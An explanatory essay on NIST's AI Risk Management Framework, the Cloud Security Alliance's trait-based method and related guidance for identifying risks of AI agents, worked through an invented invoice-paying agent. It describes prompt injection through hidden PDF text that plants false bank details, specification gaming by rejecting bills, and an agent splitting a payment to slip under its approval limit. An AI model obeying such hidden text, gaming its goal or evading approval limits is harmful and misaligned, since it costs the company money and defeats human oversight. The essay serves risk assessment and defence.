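# How Governance Frameworks Identify the Risks of AI Agents

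## What identifying the risks of an AI agent involves

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools, with limited human direction. Companies already use agents to write software, answer customers and do routine office work. To limit the damage an agent might do, people first have to work out what that damage could be and how it could happen. Standards bodies, governments, security agencies and industry groups have published frameworks for this task, which set out what an organisation should ask about a system, in what order, and what it should write down. The frameworks differ on where to start looking for risks, and the starting point affects which risks a team finds.

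### What an agent consists of

The word "agent" has no single agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singaporean regulator IMDA, instead describes features that most agents share, namely some ability to plan, decide and act independently, over several steps, towards a goal set by a user. *Secure Agentic System Design* (2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, notes that "agent" can refer to a whole service, one part of a larger workflow, or a single running copy of a program. Two copies of the same code may even count as different agents if they work with different data. The definition a team chooses determines what it examines. If it counts only the AI model as the agent, it will leave out the payment system the model can reach.

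Most descriptions of AI agents include the same few parts. The model, usually a large language model, interprets its input and decides what to do next. Instructions written in ordinary language set out the agent's role and limits. Tools let it act on other systems, for example by searching a database or sending an email. Memory carries information from one task to the next. Permissions determine which systems and data it may read or change. Many agents also hand work to other agents, which have parts of their own. The Cloud Security Alliance counts tools and memory among the places where an attacker can get in, although it does not consider them agents because they make no decisions themselves.

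US federal documents issued since October 2026 often call AI "super intelligence" (SI), because Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence" outside statutes. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, as *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) explains. An "SI agent" in a federal document is therefore an AI agent, and it need not exceed human ability at anything.

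### An invented example: the invoice agent

Suppose a company gives an AI agent the routine job of handling its smaller bills.

The invoice agent reads suppliers' emails and invoices and checks each invoice against a database of the company's orders. If the details match and the sum is under $5,000, it pays without human approval. Larger invoices go to an employee to approve. The agent keeps information about suppliers from earlier dealings, and it can have a second agent look up a supplier on the web. It runs under one service account, a login for a program instead of a person, which gives it access to the mailbox, the order database and the payment system.

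### Finding a risk, estimating it, controlling it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks". The process covers risk sources, events, their causes and their potential consequences, according to a note to the definition that the Estonian glossary AKIT reproduces in its *risk identification* entry. A risk source is anything a risk arises from, such as a component, a design choice, a capability, a person or a circumstance.

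Risk analysis follows identification and estimates how likely and how severe each identified risk is. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and the US standards institute NIST defines it in much the same terms. It makes sense to choose controls, the measures that make a risk less likely or less harmful, only after this analysis. ISO's standard for risks of any kind, *Risk management* (2018), uses the same order. Identification, analysis and evaluation (deciding which risks need action) make up the assessment, and treatment follows.

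Suppose a supplier who has not heard back sends the same invoice again under a new reference number. The company has already paid, but the order database shows only that the order exists, so the invoice agent pays again. Identifying this risk means writing down its source (the database lacks a payment record), its cause (the supplier's reminder), the event (the second payment) and the consequence (lost money, or at least a phone call to recover it). Analysing it would mean estimating how many suppliers send reminders with new numbers, how often the agent would miss the match, how large the sums are and how readily suppliers return them. A sensible control would be to record each payment against its order and block a second one.

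Teams can easily confuse identifying a risk with estimating or controlling it. "Nobody approves payments under $5,000" describes a missing control, and it becomes a risk only once someone says what could happen as a result. A subtler mistake is to estimate too early. Someone who thinks an event is far-fetched may never write it down, so nobody else gets a chance to disagree. Teams can correct a bad estimate later, when losses are higher than expected, but a risk that was never listed gets no estimate or control of its own. General precautions, such as narrow permissions, may still reduce it.

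ISO's definition also lists historical data, theoretical analysis, expert opinion and the needs of the people concerned as sources for identifying risks. There is little historical data on agents, so teams rely more on the other three sources and on whatever method they use to structure their thinking.

### Why agents are harder to assess than systems that only produce text

IMDA and the Cloud Security Alliance disagree somewhat about how new the risks are. IMDA considers them familiar because agents are software built on language models, so they inherit ordinary software flaws as well as the models' known faults, such as hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods). The Cloud Security Alliance wants a bigger change of outlook. It argues that traditional software security assumes predictable behaviour and well-defined states, whereas an agent may come up with a strategy that its developers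 never considered. For the invoice agent, IMDA seems right that the outcomes are familiar, since companies lost money to double payments and forged invoices long before AI. But the routes to those outcomes may be new, and a team has to find them.

Because an agent acts, its mistakes can take effect before anyone notices them. If a chatbot misreads an invoice, an employee still has to make the payment and may notice the error first, but the invoice agent sends the money itself. Its speed and the volume of payments increase the possible loss. The $5,000 limit caps each payment but not the total, so a thousand payments of $4,999 would come to almost $5 million. A model's good record as a chatbot also doesn't establish how it will behave when it can use tools. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) cites three studies from 2025 as evidence that agents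 are more prone to unsafe behaviour than the models they are built on.

An agent's errors can also compound across steps. IMDA gives the example of a supply-chain agent that hallucinates a stock figure, which leads later steps to order far too much or too little. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes twenty steps without a mistake in 0.98²⁰ of its runs, or about 67%. The real figure could be higher or lower, because agents sometimes catch their own errors and one error tends to cause others. The number of possible paths is a bigger problem for identifying risks. An agent that makes six tool calls, choosing each time among five tools, can follow 5⁶ = 15,625 different sequences. Most of them will be harmless or absurd, but there are too many to examine one at a time, and looking at each tool separately will miss the harms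 that arise from a combination.

Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, who can hide instructions in it that the agent then follows as if its user had given them. This is called prompt injection. It works because a language model processes the company's instructions, a supplier's email and search results as one body of text, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Web searches can also bring in hostile instructions.

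An attacker could send the invoice agent a PDF with white text on a white background, telling it to treat the sender as a verified supplier and save a new bank account. An employee who opened the file would see an ordinary invoice. In conventional invoice fraud, the forger hopes a false account number will get past the company's checks, whereas the hidden instruction is meant to switch those checks off. An attacker could reach the invoice agent through its inbox or, less obviously, through any web page that the second agent reads and passes along. If the invoice agent saves the false bank details to memory, they will remain there after someone deletes the email.

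Agents also hold credentials. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal an agent's keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. Whoever has the keys can act under a trusted identity, and the activity may look normal to intrusion detection tools. An agent's assigned task is therefore a poor guide to what it could do. The invoice agent is meant to pay invoices, but its service account may also be able to alter orders or read the whole mailbox, and only a check of the account will reveal that.

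Finally, tools and permissions change after approval. The agencies describe a procurement agent to which an organisation gives broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews those permissions only once, at deployment, and other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in its workflow and gains the power to modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. The case is hypothetical, so it does not show how often this happens, but it requires no unusual assumptions. Even a single new tool can add several capabilities, such as the connector Khoo and colleagues mention to the code-hosting site GitHub, which lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit its own code. A team therefore has to review its list of risks whenever a tool, a permission or a connected agent changes.

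### Five places to start

No team can list every path an agent might take, so each framework needs a way to focus the search for risks. The published frameworks use five starting points.

- **Context and affected people:** the team first establishes what the agent is for, where it will operate and who could gain or lose from its work.
- **Design traits:** the Cloud Security Alliance starts from basic aspects of how an agentic system behaves, such as how it controls its agents, and looks for the weaknesses that go with each.
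- **Known threats:** in threat modelling, a team describes the system's parts and searches them in a structured way for possible attacks and failures, usually with the help of a published list.
- **Capabilities:** Khoo and colleagues start from the actions an agent can carry out by itself, such as making payments or searching the internet.
- **Consequences:** a US bank regulator's framework puts the emphasis on how much harm would follow if the agent failed or someone misused it.

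A team's starting point affects which risks of the web lookup it notices first. A team that starts from known threats will quickly notice that anyone can publish a page for the second agent to read, but it may well overlook a small supplier with no website, whose invoices are repeatedly held up because the agent cannot confirm that the business exists. A team that starts from the affected people would probably think of that supplier early, but might take much longer to consider a hostile web page.

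Organisations can combine starting points, and some frameworks encourage it. The Cloud Security Alliance, for instance, suggests using its traits inside a threat-modelling exercise. In practice, the effort required limits this. Khoo and colleagues regard threat modelling as highly complex, especially for developers without cybersecurity training, and they consider a customised, in-depth assessment of every agent unsustainable. They are promoting their own framework, but the complaint is plausible for any company that runs dozens of agents and employs only a few people who can assess them.

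## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of any AI system in any sector. Congress requested it in a 2020 law, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023 after consulting the public on two drafts. A team that follows it starts by considering the system's context and the people it affects.

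The framework is voluntary, but *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that it is increasingly an expected baseline among US agencies and in procurement. Colorado's original AI Act recognised it as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

The framework came out two months after ChatGPT and does not define agents separately. However, its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include them, because it covers machines that operate with varying levels of autonomy and output decisions that influence "real or virtual environments". NIST also listed a system's interactions with other AI systems as one of the ways risks can emerge.

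### Risk, harm and the four functions

NIST defines risk by likelihood and impact. Because the impact can be good or bad, a team using the framework records expected benefits alongside possible harms.

The framework groups harms by who or what suffers them: people, organisations or ecosystems. Harm to people includes harm to communities and to society at large. An organisation can lose money, data or its reputation. Ecosystems include supply chains and the financial system as well as the natural environment. The invoice agent would harm the company by paying a forged invoice, or a supplier by wrongly holding back a payment. If hundreds of companies used the same agent and it held back payments for the same mistaken reason, a whole supply chain could run short of cash at once.

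NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the framework's central chapter, divides AI risk management into four functions. Govern covers the policies, roles and habits that an organisation needs before it looks at any particular system. In Map, the organisation establishes the context and identifies the risks. It analyses and tests them in Measure, and in Manage it decides which to treat and how. The functions break down into categories and then into 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, and the user decides how to reach it. Map 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

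According to NIST, users may skip some of the subcategories or take them in a different order. NIST expects most organisations to put Govern in place first and then move on to Map.

### Map, category by category

Most of the identification happens in Map, which has five categories and 18 subcategories.

In Map 1, the team establishes the system's context by writing down what the system is for, who will use it, what those users expect, where it will run, and which laws and norms apply. The team also records the system's possible good and bad effects, and the assumptions behind these answers. The assumptions are easy to skip, but recording them is probably the most productive part, because colleagues can challenge an assumption once it is written down. NIST wants people from several disciplines and backgrounds to do this work, since a diverse team has more opportunities to identify problems.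 The remaining subcategories connect the system to the organisation's mission, business case, requirements and risk tolerance, which is how much risk it will accept to achieve its objectives. NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerance, but concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be of much use where nobody can settle on one.

In **Map 2**, the team categorises the system by defining its tasks and the methods it uses to carry them out. NIST's examples of methods are classifiers, generative models and recommenders, all of which produce something for a person or another program to use. An agent does not fit these examples well, because it may contain a generative model but its most important product is an action. The team also documents the limits of the system's knowledge, how people will use and oversee its output, and how it plans to test the system, including whether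 the test data are representative.

**Map 3: capabilities, benefits and costs.** The team compares the benefits it expects with the harm errors could cause, financial or otherwise. It also sets the scope of the application, decides how skilled the operators must be, and defines how people will oversee the system. For agents, much depends on how thoroughly the team applies Map 3.3, which ties the scope to the system's capability. A hurried team could satisfy this subcategory by copying a sentence from the project proposal instead of checking everything the agent could do with its permissions.

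In **Map 4**, the team looks for technical and legal risks, such as intellectual property infringement, in every component of the system, including software and data from other organisations. It also lists the internal controls that apply to each component. Few companies train their own models, so the model at the centre of an agent usually comes from a supplier. NIST warns that a developer may measure risk differently from the company that deploys the system, and may not disclose its method.

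Finally, in **Map 5**, the team estimates the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified. It can draw on the expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. It also arranges regular contact with the people who build, run or are affected by the system.

In ISO's terms, the estimates in Map 5 are risk analysis, so Map covers two stages that ISO keeps separate. The wording of Map 5.1 also assumes that a list of impacts already exists, but none of the 18 subcategories is a step for drawing one up. The entries have to come from earlier work, mainly the possible effects in Map 1.1, the costs of errors in Map 3.2 and the component risks in Map 4.1. This can work, but a team that treats those subcategories as background paperwork will have few impacts to estimate in Map 5.

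After completing the Map function, the organisation should know enough to make an initial decision about whether to go ahead, or whether the task needs AI. NIST expects it to return to Map as the system's context and capabilities change. Giving an agent a new tool would be a clear reason to do so.

### Risks that appear late or resist measurement

Risk identification continues under Measure, although most of that function concerns testing. Measure 3.1 calls for people and procedures to be in place to "identify and track existing, unanticipated, and emergent AI risks", based partly on how the system performs in real use. Suppose the invoice agent also recommends whether to approve each large invoice, and its recommendations are right for six months. The employee who approves those invoices may stop reading them. That risk did not exist when the team first ran Map, and a test of the model would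 not reveal it, so someone has to watch how people work with the agent.

Measure 3.3 provides another way to identify risks, a channel for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. For example, a supplier whose invoices keep stalling would know about the fault long before the company did. But these reports arrive after the harm has begun, which is a more serious limitation for a system that moves money than for one that drafts text.

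The framework also covers risks that nobody knows how to measure. Under Measure 1.1, the team chooses metrics for the risks it found in Map, starting with the most significant, and documents those it will not or cannot measure so that they stay on the list. NIST adds that failing to measure a risk does not imply that it is either high or low. Under Measure 3.2, the organisation considers ways to track these risks anyway. For instance, nobody can predict how often attackers will invent a kind of hidden instruction that gets past the invoice agent's filters, but the company can count the suspicious documents it catches and watch for a change.

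NIST gives several reasons to distrust a team's risk measurements. Laboratory results may differ from those in real use, and some risks stay hidden until a system changes. AI systems are also hard to compare with people because they carry out tasks differently. For example, an invoice agent might make fewer errors than a clerk but lose more money if it repeats one error across hundreds of payments in an afternoon.

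### The Generative AI Profile and its twelve risks

NIST uses profiles to adapt the general framework to one technology or sector. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, directed NIST to write a generative AI companion to the framework, covering AI that produces text, images or other content. NIST released the final Generative AI Profile on 26 July 2024. According to Dhiman, it contains more than 200 suggested actions, grouped under the framework's four functions. Unlike the main framework, it also includes a risk taxonomy, which covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

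| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that a model states with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and advice to commit crimes or self-harm |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data |
| Environmental impacts | Energy use and carbon emissions |
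| Harmful bias or homogenization | Social biases, and outputs that are too alike |
| Human-AI configuration | Over-reliance and other unhealthy ways of working with a system |
| Information integrity | False or misleading information on a large scale |
| Information security | Attacks on the system, and help for attacks on others |
| Intellectual property | Copying of protected works |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Includes sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults |
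| Value chain and component integration | Third-party parts that nobody has checked properly |

Most of the entries concern harmful content or the harms of making and spreading it, which is reasonable for a chatbot or an image generator. Several also apply to agents. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) gives data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, as an example under information security. Prompt injection belongs under the same entry. Confabulation is more dangerous in an agent, which may act on its own false statement. The value chain entry covers the outside model and the tools, and the human-AI configuration entry covers the employee who stopped reading the invoices. The invoice agent also handles personal data, such as the names and bank details of self-employed suppliers.

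Most of the gaps involve harm that comes from an action. The profile has no entry for agents that hold more permissions than their task requires, errors that build up over many steps, agents that mislead one another, or agents that pursue their goals in ways their owners would reject. A team can stretch the existing entries to cover some of these, for example by treating an attack that exploits excessive permissions as an information security problem. But the double payment after a supplier's reminder fits none of the twelve risks, because the agent states nothing false and nobody attacks it. The main framework would still cover the case, since NIST counts "valid and reliable" among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, but a team that used the twelve risks as its list could easily miss it.

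### NIST's work on agents in 2026

NIST turned to agents directly in January 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which invited developers, deployers and security researchers to send in evidence by 9 March. The centre set aside the flaws that agents share with other software and named three sources of new risk:

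- adversarial data, which can reach a model during training or while it is working, as in prompt injection;
- models in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor;
- models that nobody has tampered with, but which behave in harmful ways all the same.

The last item covers misaligned objectives and specification gaming, in which a model meets its stated goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose. For example, an invoice agent told to reduce the number of unpaid bills might do so by rejecting them. The Generative AI Profile has no entry for this, so the request goes beyond the profile here. In another respect the request is narrower, because it covers only security. It would not cover a small supplier's long wait for payment, for instance.

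One of the questions NIST most wanted answered was which methods developers could use to "anticipate, identify, and assess" threats to agents. It also asked how mature those methods were. The framework was three years old by then. When NIST listed its own resources on the subject, it cited the framework's discussion of secure systems and the security subcategories in Measure, but not Map. NIST evidently did not think it had already answered the question, though this doesn't prove that Map is useless for agents.

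On 17 February 2026 the centre followed up with the AI Agent Standards Initiative. Judging by NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it aims to get companies to adopt agents at least as much as to make agents safe. It has three parts: industry-led standards, along with US leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols through which agents can work together; and research on agent security and identity. Only the research bears directly on risk. NIST has continued the work on identity with a series of posts on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation, the second of which is *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Identity and authorisation matter for the invoice agent, which does everything under one service account.

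In October 2026 the centre, by then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, published guidance on incidents with two security agencies. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) helps to fill the gap left by the profile. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits set by its operator. The examples include unauthorised financial transactions. The invoice agent would cause a control incident if it found a $9,000 invoice stuck in the approval queue and cleared it by making two payments of $4,500. If hidden text in a PDF had told it to split the payment, the agencies would regard the action as instructed and look elsewhere for the primary cause. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train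 or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say some practices may also apply to companies that deploy them.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting where more than 400 people discussed incidents, including harms from malfunctions and unintended actions. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents.

### The revision, and the missing agent profile

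NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework itself but has not yet released a new version, and the original text commits it to a formal review with outside input only by 2028. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). None of these instructions concerns agents, but the one on diversity, equity and inclusion could affect how organisations identify risks, because Map 1.2 calls for a team that reflects demographic diversity and broad experience. If the revision drops that wording and organisations consult a narrower group as a result, they may well find fewer risks.

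NIST has no official profile for agents either. Its page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, lists the Generative AI Profile and a concept note of 7 April 2026 for a profile on critical infrastructure. *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that NIST updated on 30 September 2026, still includes the concept note.

Organizations outside NIST have tried to supply the missing agent profile. The Cloud Security Alliance has drafted an unofficial one, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written another. Commentators at Stanford consider the Berkeley profile better at identifying risks than at specifying controls. That weakness matters less to a team still listing its risks than to one deciding how to address them.

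In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) think the framework's basic concepts are poorly suited to agents. NIST treats autonomy as a scale from fully manual to fully autonomous, but they argue that an agent differs in structure from other AI systems because it runs in a loop and uses tools. They also argue that NIST's testing procedures suit a fixed output that someone can compare with a known answer, whereas an agent may take a different path each time. They conclude that the framework is structurally inadequate for auditing agents.

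The framework does direct little attention to tools and permissions, and the examples in Map 2 support this criticism. The criticism of testing seems overstated. A company can give an agent the same hundred invoices in a test environment, let it take any path, and check where it sent the money. The framework also calls for monitoring in production and tracking unanticipated risks, neither of which assumes a fixed output. Agents can also differ structurally from other AI systems and still vary in autonomy. The invoice agent runs in the same loop whether or not a person approves its payments, but the approval makes a considerable difference to the risk. A profile could probably fill most of the gaps by adding a few outcomes to Map, such as a record of every tool and permission, a list of the agents that exchange information, and a list of irreversible actions.

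### Outcomes without a technique

A more general complaint, which applies to every kind of AI system, is that the framework names the results an organisation should reach but provides no technique for reaching them. This concern dates from the framework's release. *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (Nextgov, 2023) reports that, at a panel after the release, Navrina Singh, chief executive of the AI company Credo AI, praised Govern for meeting a need that most of her customers had. She said the next step was to make Map, Measure and Manage work in specific uses.

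NIST has good reason to build its framework on outcomes, because the framework has to serve hospitals, banks and software companies and outlast particular technologies. Dhiman likewise notes that such a framework can remain applicable as the technology shifts. A technique for auditing the classifiers of 2023 would help little with agents, but the instruction to record a system's purpose, users and limits still makes sense. NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for organisations that want more direction.

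The defence explains why the framework is general, but it does not help a team work out what could go wrong with a particular agent. Two competent teams could achieve every outcome in Map for the same agent and still produce very different lists of risks, and nothing in the subcategories would show which list was better. A framework this general relies on its users to bring their own method, and many will not have one for agents. Dhiman, who is sympathetic to the framework, still describes a widening gap between agentic AI and all three of the instruments he compares, which also include the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. It seems best to use Map to decide what a team has to know and whom it should ask, and to add a technique with more specific prompts.

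### Running Map on the invoice agent

A company applying Map to the invoice agent might begin with a meeting of someone from accounts, a security engineer, a lawyer and the manager who wants the agent. Inviting a supplier or two would help.

For Map 1, the group records that the agent pays routine bills, that its users are the accounts staff, and that suppliers depend on it without using it. The relevant laws cover payment terms, tax records and personal data. The group also lists its assumptions, including that the company owes the money if an invoice matches an order. The accounts clerk objects that suppliers often send reminders under new invoice numbers, and so the group finds the double payment without needing any knowledge of AI. A supplier points out that a second assumption, that every genuine supplier has a website, is wrong. The manager sets the risk tolerance at $2,000 a month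 in unrecovered payments.

The group's discussion of Map 2 is shorter. The agent reads documents, compares them with orders and sends payments, so none of NIST's three examples describes it fully. It is more useful to consider how people oversee the agent's output. Nobody sees its output for invoices under $5,000 until the money has been sent. This is only a missing control, so the group still has to identify what could happen as a result. The clerk suggests that a dishonest supplier could split a $9,800 bill into two of $4,900, and the group adds this to the list.

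Under Map 3, they compare the expected saving, perhaps 60 hours of work a month, with the harm errors could cause. A late payment may lose the company a supplier's goodwill, and they should record that loss even though it has no price. To define the agent's scope, the engineer checks its service account and finds that it can change orders as well as read them, so the agent could make any invoice match by editing the order. The manager neither intended nor knew about this access.

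Map 4 requires a list of components: the model, the mailbox, the order database, the payment system, the software that extracts text from PDFs, and the second agent with its web search. The model's supplier may update it without much notice, so behaviour the company tested in March could differ in June. The engineer knows about prompt injection and adds it to the entries for the mailbox and the web search. Map 4 doesn't mention prompt injection, and without her the group might have recorded only that the PDF software sometimes misreads a figure.

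The company makes its estimates in Map 5. Suppose it receives 500 small invoices a month, 2% of them are reminders under new numbers, and the agent pays half of those a second time. The agent would then make 500 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 5 double payments a month. At an average of $1,200 each, the company would overpay by $6,000 a month. If suppliers return 80% of that, the loss is $1,200 a month, which is within the tolerance, although staff also spend time recovering the money.

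Prompt injection is much harder to estimate. The group can work out a plausible magnitude. If an attacker replaces the bank details of a supplier who sends ten $4,000 invoices a month, and the supplier complains after a month, $40,000 has gone to the wrong account. But the group has no records of its own for estimating the likelihood, and public incident reports can show that such attacks happen but not how often this company should expect one. They enter the risk without a probability and note under Measure 1.1 that they cannot yet measure it.

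The group would be less likely to find a risk that depends on several components at once. For example, false bank details could pass from a web page through the second agent into the invoice agent's memory, while each component does roughly what its entry in Map 4 leads the group to expect. Map has no step for tracing information from one component to the next, so finding this risk would depend on the engineer thinking of it.

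The group then has to make its initial decision. A conventional program could match invoices to orders and send the payments, and it would not follow instructions hidden in a PDF. The company may need a language model only to read the suppliers' emails, which come in many different formats. If so, the best result of Map could be a smaller agent with no access to the payment system.

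## The Cloud Security Alliance's trait-based approach

NIST's Map function works best when someone on the team already knows how agents go wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance's paper *Secure Agentic System Design* records some of that knowledge. The Alliance's AI Technology and Risk Working Group released it on 30 July 2025 and updated it about a week later. The paper breaks agentic systems into design choices and lists the weaknesses that tend to come with each. A team identifies risks by working out which of these choices apply to its own system and reading the matching entries. The working group wrote mainly for the people who design and secure agentic systems, and wants them to start early, while they can still change the design.

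### Traits instead of architecture types

The Cloud Security Alliance considers it tempting but unrealistic to sort agentic systems into a few types, such as "supervisory" (one agent directs the others) and "networked" (agents deal with one another directly), and list the risks of each. Its reason is that companies mix features of several types to suit their needs, constraints and tolerance for risk. Fully decentralised systems, for instance, are rare, and most systems leave some decisions to individual agents while keeping central oversight for matters such as security. A designer therefore learns more by asking which functions are decentralised than whether the whole system is.

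The paper instead uses traits, such as the way agents exchange information, and patterns, which are the forms a trait can take. Exchanging information through a shared database is one pattern. A system can show different patterns of the same trait in different places.

The invoice agent would count as supervisory because it directs a second agent. A similar system that made each payment under the login of the clerk who asked for it would also count as supervisory. A team that looked only at that label would miss that someone who hijacked the invoice agent could use everything its service account can reach, while someone who hijacked the other system would have only that clerk's permissions.

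### The seven categories

The paper has seven categories of traits. Between them they contain 18 patterns and about 40 named risks.

The control and orchestration trait concerns who directs the agents. Under centralised orchestration, a single component issues all the instructions, so an attacker who takes it over can send harmful commands to agents designed to obey it. Decentralised control removes that single target by letting agents decide for themselves, but it makes rules harder to enforce consistently. It also creates the risk that an input goes unvalidated because each agent relies on another to have checked it, which can happen without an attacker or a faulty agent.

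The interaction and communication category distinguishes agents that communicate directly from those that communicate indirectly, by changing something they share, such as a database, a task queue or a file. Indirect communication scales well, but agents tend to treat whatever is in the shared store as valid, so one false entry can mislead all of them. With direct communication, a hijacked agent can request sensitive data from its usual partner, and the request will look like ordinary traffic.

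Agents' planning ranges from reactive to plan-based, and most systems combine the two. A reactive agent takes a set action whenever a certain condition arises. It is quick and simple, but anyone who learns the rule can trigger the action. A plan-based agent works out a sequence of steps before it acts, so false information at the start can distort the whole sequence. The Cloud Security Alliance also warns of "completion bias" in plan-based agents, which may treat security limits as obstacles to their goal.

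Perception and context concerns how much an agent knows when it makes a decision. An agent with limited perception works from a few direct inputs and has blind spots. Contextual perception adds history, background knowledge and information about its surroundings, which usually improves decisions but gives an attacker more to tamper with. An attacker could feed the agent slightly false material for months without sending a message that looks suspicious.

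The learning and knowledge sharing trait covers how widely agents share what they learn. Local learning stays with the agent role that acquired it, while global learning spreads to other roles. False knowledge can spread in the same way. A company can roll back one agent's memory fairly easily, but once false knowledge has passed among several agents, problems may appear far from where it entered. According to the paper, unrestricted global learning was neither practical nor common in 2025, and real systems shared knowledge within narrower limits.

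The trust category has three patterns. In boundary-based trust, anything inside a perimeter, such as a company's internal network, is trusted by default. An outsider can exploit this by sending a harmless-looking request to an agent inside, which then carries it out with privileges the outsider lacks. Transactional trust requires a new check at each interaction, though an attacker may be able to split a harmful operation into steps that each pass. Continuous verification monitors behaviour throughout, but it depends on a model of normal behaviour that becomes outdated as the agents change.

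Tool usage covers both how an agent reaches its tools and whose authority it uses. An agent may call tools directly, or it may have to go through a broker, a separate service that checks each request. The tools may run under the agent's own identity, under the credentials of the person using it, or under separate accounts that each have only the permissions one function needs. An agent with direct access can chain permitted tools to produce an effect no designer intended. A broker makes checks more consistent, but it receives only the agent's request and not the reason for it, so a valid request with a bad purpose may still get through.

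The Cloud Security Alliance accepts that the categories overlap. For example, the invoice agent's memory of its suppliers could come under perception or learning. The overlap does little harm if the team reads both entries, since the purpose is to find risks, not to classify the system correctly.

### Five steps from a design to a list of risks

The paper turns its catalogue into a procedure with five steps.

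1. The team sets the scope. It records the system's purpose, what the agents should be able to do, who will interact with them, any performance constraints, how sensitive the data are, the main security goals, and what should happen if the system fails or an attacker takes it over.
2. The team identifies the traits that matter and the pattern each one takes. The result is a profile of the system.
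3. The team reads the risks listed for each pattern, answers the accompanying questions and considers how the patterns affect one another.
4. The team chooses mitigations for those risks and adapts them to its own system. It adds them to a set of general protections that every agentic system should have, including minimal permissions, validation of inputs and monitoring for unusual behaviour.
5. The team keeps watching the agents and returns to steps 2 to 4 from time to time, perhaps with the help of an audit or a red-team exercise, in which people attack the system to test it.

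Step 2 is the most distinctive part of the method, although it identifies no risks itself. It consists of questions about the agent's design, most of which engineers can answer by looking at the system. Starting with "What could go wrong?" is much harder, and the answers depend heavily on who takes part. The drawback of Step 2 is that a company has to know how its agent works. One that buys a finished product may not know whether a broker checks the tool calls and will have to ask the vendor.

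In step 3, the team chooses from nearly 60 "key questions for system designers", most of which come with a short explanation. To answer the best ones, the team has to describe an event. One question, under centralised orchestration, is what the worst action is that an attacker could take after compromising the controlling component. The Cloud Security Alliance calls this a "blast radius exercise". The team would have to say that an attacker could send any number of payments just under $5,000 and alter the orders to make the payments look legitimate, not just that the invoice agent is a single point of failure.

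Another question is what happens if two agents act on the same input at the same moment. Suppose the company runs two copies of the invoice agent to clear a month-end backlog. Both could pick up the same invoice, match it to an order and pay it. The supplier would not have sent a reminder, so even the accounts clerk might not have thought of this way of paying twice.

Other questions are about which safeguards exist, such as mechanisms that validate the contextual information an agent relies on. If the answer is "none", the team still has to work out what risk the missing control creates. The explanations often help, but some seem to belong to a different question. For example, the one below a question about conflicts between an agent's goal and its security requirements is about the danger of reusing old plans.

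### Risks that come from combinations

The Cloud Security Alliance expects many vulnerabilities to come from combinations of design choices that may each look harmless alone. It offers no figures, but such risks could plausibly go unnoticed in a large company, where the people who decide how an agent plans may never meet the people who set the internal network's trust rules.

As an example, the paper suggests that combining reactive actions with boundary-based trust might carry different risks from a design that uses plan-based actions. It does not explain the difference in detail, but its separate entries on the two patterns make it possible to infer one. A reactive agent responds to a given input in the same way each time, so an attacker who finds a message that triggers a harmful action can use it repeatedly. Under boundary-based trust, other components will accept the resulting request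 because it comes from inside the system. A plan-based agent would be harder to trigger reliably, but it might be more likely to work around a limit.

Permitted actions can combine in a similar way. One agent may retrieve data it is allowed to see, and another may then use those data in a sensitive operation it is allowed to perform. Neither agent breaks a rule, but together they do something that nobody authorised. The paper lists this under direct communication.

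Apart from such cases, the catalogue has entries only for single patterns, not for pairs of traits. Under Step 3, a team should pay attention to interactions, but the step includes no procedure for finding them. A team could check each pair in turn. A system with ten patterns has 45 pairs, which would take just under four hours at five minutes each. Its 120 possible groups of three would take another ten hours, so most teams would probably stop at pairs.

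### One design choice followed to its mitigations

The entry for "agent service identity" shows how the whole method is supposed to work. In this pattern, every tool runs under one account that belongs to the agent, no matter who is using the agent.

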